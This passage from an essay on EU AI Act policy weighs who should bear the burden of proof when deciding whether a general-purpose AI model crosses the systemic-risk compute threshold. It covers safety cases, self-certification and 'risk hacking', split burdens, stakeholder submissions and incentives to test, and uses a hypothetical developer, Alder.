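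Lawyers might object that Alder is entitled to a decision about its own model, not about models in general. Kaplow discusses the controversy over using such base rates in court, but argues that ignoring them would be harmful when a decision controls future conduct, as it would be in medicine. The Commission can also adjust the starting probability for each model, for example according to how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

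The answer depends on how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. If it were 99 times as bad, the cut-off would be 0.01, and a model starting at 0.3 would stay in the class despite passing. If it were only twice as bad, the cut-off would be one third. Disagreements about the standard of proof are therefore often disagreements about how dangerous advanced models are and how expensive the duties are.

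### Putting the burden on the developer

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, that developers of frontier AI should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They were concerned that tests can miss dangers and that governments may not develop enough expertise in time. They cited industries such as aviation and medical devices, where companies make safety cases for their products.

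In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders often cannot check AI companies' safety claims because the companies are secretive and under competitive pressure. They want developers to document their risk management thoroughly, and argue that responsible companies would benefit because good records reduce their legal liability. This supports making developers produce evidence. But they also cite research that shows the limits of paperwork, which found that Japan's nuclear system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. An authority that puts the burden of proof on companies therefore still needs staff who can recognise a poor argument.

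The best reply is that a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, whereas Alder disputes whether its model is advanced enough to need one. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe, but nobody disputes that it is a nuclear plant. Bengio and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for models near the frontier and weak for ordinary models that happen to exceed an old threshold.

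Supporters of this position can also appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows preventive measures before the science is settled. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) says that in EU law such measures rest on a risk assessment. A threshold chosen in 2023 is a weak assessment of the risk from a model trained in 2027. It may justify asking Alder for evidence, but it gives little reason to disbelieve good evidence that Alder supplies.

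### Putting the burden on the regulator

The due process argument for putting the burden of proof on the Commission is that it imposes the duties and can fine companies that neglect them, so it should have to justify applying them. Kaplow adds that officials can abuse their power by concentrating resources on a political opponent or another chosen target, and that a high standard of proof makes this harder. He notes that civil proceedings against companies can be used this way, as criminal ones can.

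The compute threshold gives officials little room to treat companies unfairly, because the same number applies to everyone. They have more discretion when they judge rebuttals. If the test is whether doubt is "manifest", they could accept one company's forecast and reject a similar one from a company they dislike. The duty to give reasons helps, but published decisions would help more, because providers could then compare how they were treated.

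Small companies object that the cost of preparing a rebuttal does not fall in proportion to a company's size, so an expense that a large developer barely notices may be serious for a small one. Proving that a model lacks a capability is hard for any company, since even a thousand failed attempts at a task leave a small chance that the model would succeed on another.

Some economists think that putting the burden on the regulator can also improve companies' behaviour. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, placing the burden on the other party maximises the dispute's effect on incentives. This result applies better to a dispute over whether Alder protected its model against theft than to one over classification, because the law is meant to discourage poor security but not capable models.

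One argument for keeping the burden on providers is that the Commission has few staff and limited powers to test a model before it is classified. If the Commission had to prove every case, many high-impact models would be on the market without the extra duties while officials gathered evidence, and providers would gain from delay. At present the Commission has little to lose from delay, because providers must meet the duties while they wait for its decision. A deadline for that decision, like the 45 working days in the Digital Markets Act, would address much of the small companies' complaint without shifting the burden of proof.

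### Developer self-certification

Under self-certification, the developer decides whether its model belongs in the class and the regulator checks later, as in the exemption in early versions of California's SB 1047. This is quick and suits an authority with few staff. The AI Act uses a version of self-certification for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Systems used in certain sensitive areas count as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider remove its system from that category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk.

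Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting companies decide how to measure risk invites "risk hacking", in which a company chooses or manipulates measurements to get a lower classification. They note that the Act lists some conditions that indicate an absence of significant risk but gives no general criteria, and that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. An AI developer would have similar freedom if it could choose its own benchmarks to show that its model was ordinary.

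DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who choose how to test their own products. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner could improve the information available by raising the standard for certification. This suggests a workable form of self-certification for AI. The Commission would choose the tests and set a demanding cut-off, and a provider whose finished model scored well below it could certify the result and leave the class at once. Providers with borderline models would still need a decision. This would not help Alder in March, when it has no finished model to certify.

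### Splitting the burden

A fourth option is to require the provider to produce the evidence but leave the burden of persuasion with the regulator. Alder would have to supply its compute records, test results and transcripts, or its model would remain in the class. Once Alder had supplied them, the Commission would have to justify keeping the model there. This is close to Thayer's rule in the American debate, and it uses the provider's better access to evidence without resolving every remaining doubt against the provider.

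Critics could reply that a provider might send a few selected results and so force the Commission to prove its case, which the General Court wanted to avoid in ByteDance's case. The Commission could prevent this by specifying a minimum set of tests and not treating the provider's duty as fulfilled until it had all the results and the access needed to repeat the tests.

The other difficulty is that the standard of proof could be too high. If the Commission had to show that a model was more likely than not to be high-impact, the cut-off would be a 50% probability. At the costs in the worked example, the cut-off should be 10%, so the Commission would release many models that it ought to keep in the class, including one with a 40% chance of being high-impact.

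The Commission could bear the burden of persuasion under a lower standard. Requiring it to show at least a 10% chance that a model is high-impact has almost the same effect as requiring the provider to show with 90% confidence that it is not. The two rules differ only when the evidence falls exactly on the line. Who bears the burden of persuasion therefore matters much less than what the standard is and who must produce the evidence. The guidelines use the word "manifestly", which leaves unclear whether a provider must make its case with 60% or 95% confidence.

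The split seems the best of the four arrangements for a finished model not far above the threshold, because the provider can easily produce good evidence and the starting probability is low. Leaving both burdens on the developer makes more sense for a model trained with as much compute as the current leaders.

### What stakeholders told the Commission

The Commission consulted on its guidelines in spring 2025. Few respondents discussed the burden of proof directly, but several asked for changes that would affect it.

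FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute for scientific information, opposed using compute as the sole test. An interdisciplinary team filed its submission on 22 May, according to the institute's *Regulierung von universellen KI-Modellen* (2025). The draft guidelines proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, which the Commission later raised to 10^23. FIZ Karlsruhe replied that compute was imprecise, hard to determine and already practically obsolete. It feared that companies would use less compute to avoid regulation while their models could still cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent. It preferred criteria such as a model's possible areas of application.

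FIZ Karlsruhe was writing about the general-purpose threshold. Its criticism applies less strongly to the systemic-risk threshold, where rebuttal and designation allow for exceptions.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a mid-2025 statement in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the rules took effect on 2 August. It also proposed an alternative capability test, which it argued should be optional because benchmarks were too unsettled to provide legal certainty by themselves. The final guidelines let providers make a similar argument from capabilities, but only to rebut the presumption, which makes this option harder to use than the proposed test.

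The statement also objected to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. A small company could then become the provider of a systemic-risk model by making a minor change to a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, possibly without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. A company might also skip a minor safety improvement to stay below the threshold. This perverse result could occur only with models already just below the threshold, because small modifications take little compute.

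One proposal in the statement could serve as a template for rebuttals. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice reduced the duties for a modified model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than an already assessed original on any leading test of general capability. The statement proposed a looser rule that would require this only in most categories. Comparison with an assessed model would spare a provider from building its case from scratch. But under the looser rule, a model could qualify while exceeding the original in autonomy or scientific reasoning, which may be where the danger lies.

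France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules. Bertuzzi reported on 30 July 2025 that Bengio and other experts had asked for a rebuttal mechanism. Their request is puzzling because Article 52(2) already provides one. The experts may have wanted a procedure that companies could use more easily, or one designed for the new threshold. In either case, Bengio's support for rebuttal is compatible with his view that frontier developers should bear the burden of proof, since a developer would meet that burden by rebutting the presumption.

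### Whether the burden discourages testing

A common objection to putting the burden on developers is that it gives them a reason not to test their models, because any dangerous capability they find becomes evidence against them.

The developer of a model above the threshold mostly has an incentive to test it. If Alder presents no evidence, its model stays in the class, so a bad result doesn't worsen its classification and a good one may get the model out. The objection that developers will avoid testing is stronger when the regulator has the burden of proof, as it does for Birch's model below the threshold. Birch gains no legal benefit from a test showing that its model matches the leading ones, and the Commission might later obtain the result.

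In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and hid a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, a seller that reports none can credibly say that it never tested, and buyers have less reason to assume the worst.

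Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find a related trade-off when a firm that conceals results may be caught and fined. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. The Commission therefore cannot solve selective reporting just by threatening larger fines.

The compute presumption limits this effect, because a provider that credibly says it never tested still stays in the class. But once the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, Alder has to report substantial changes, so a new test can only hurt it. If Alder improves its model in November, it may be tempted to check that customers like the result without measuring how close the model has come to the leading models.

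Self-certification creates the same temptation at an earlier stage. If the law protects developers that make honest mistakes, a developer can keep that protection by running only the tests it expects its model to pass, and so avoid learning that its certification is wrong.

The Commission could deal with both cases by requiring specific tests at set times, such as when training ends and after any large improvement. A provider that skipped them would lose its exemption, so it could no longer benefit from ignorance. Providers would have to pay for the tests even when their models were plainly ordinary, which is a reason to keep the required tests cheap and reserve intensive ones for models that come close to the leading models. The Commission has not set such a schedule, and its guidelines leave the choice of tests largely to the provider.
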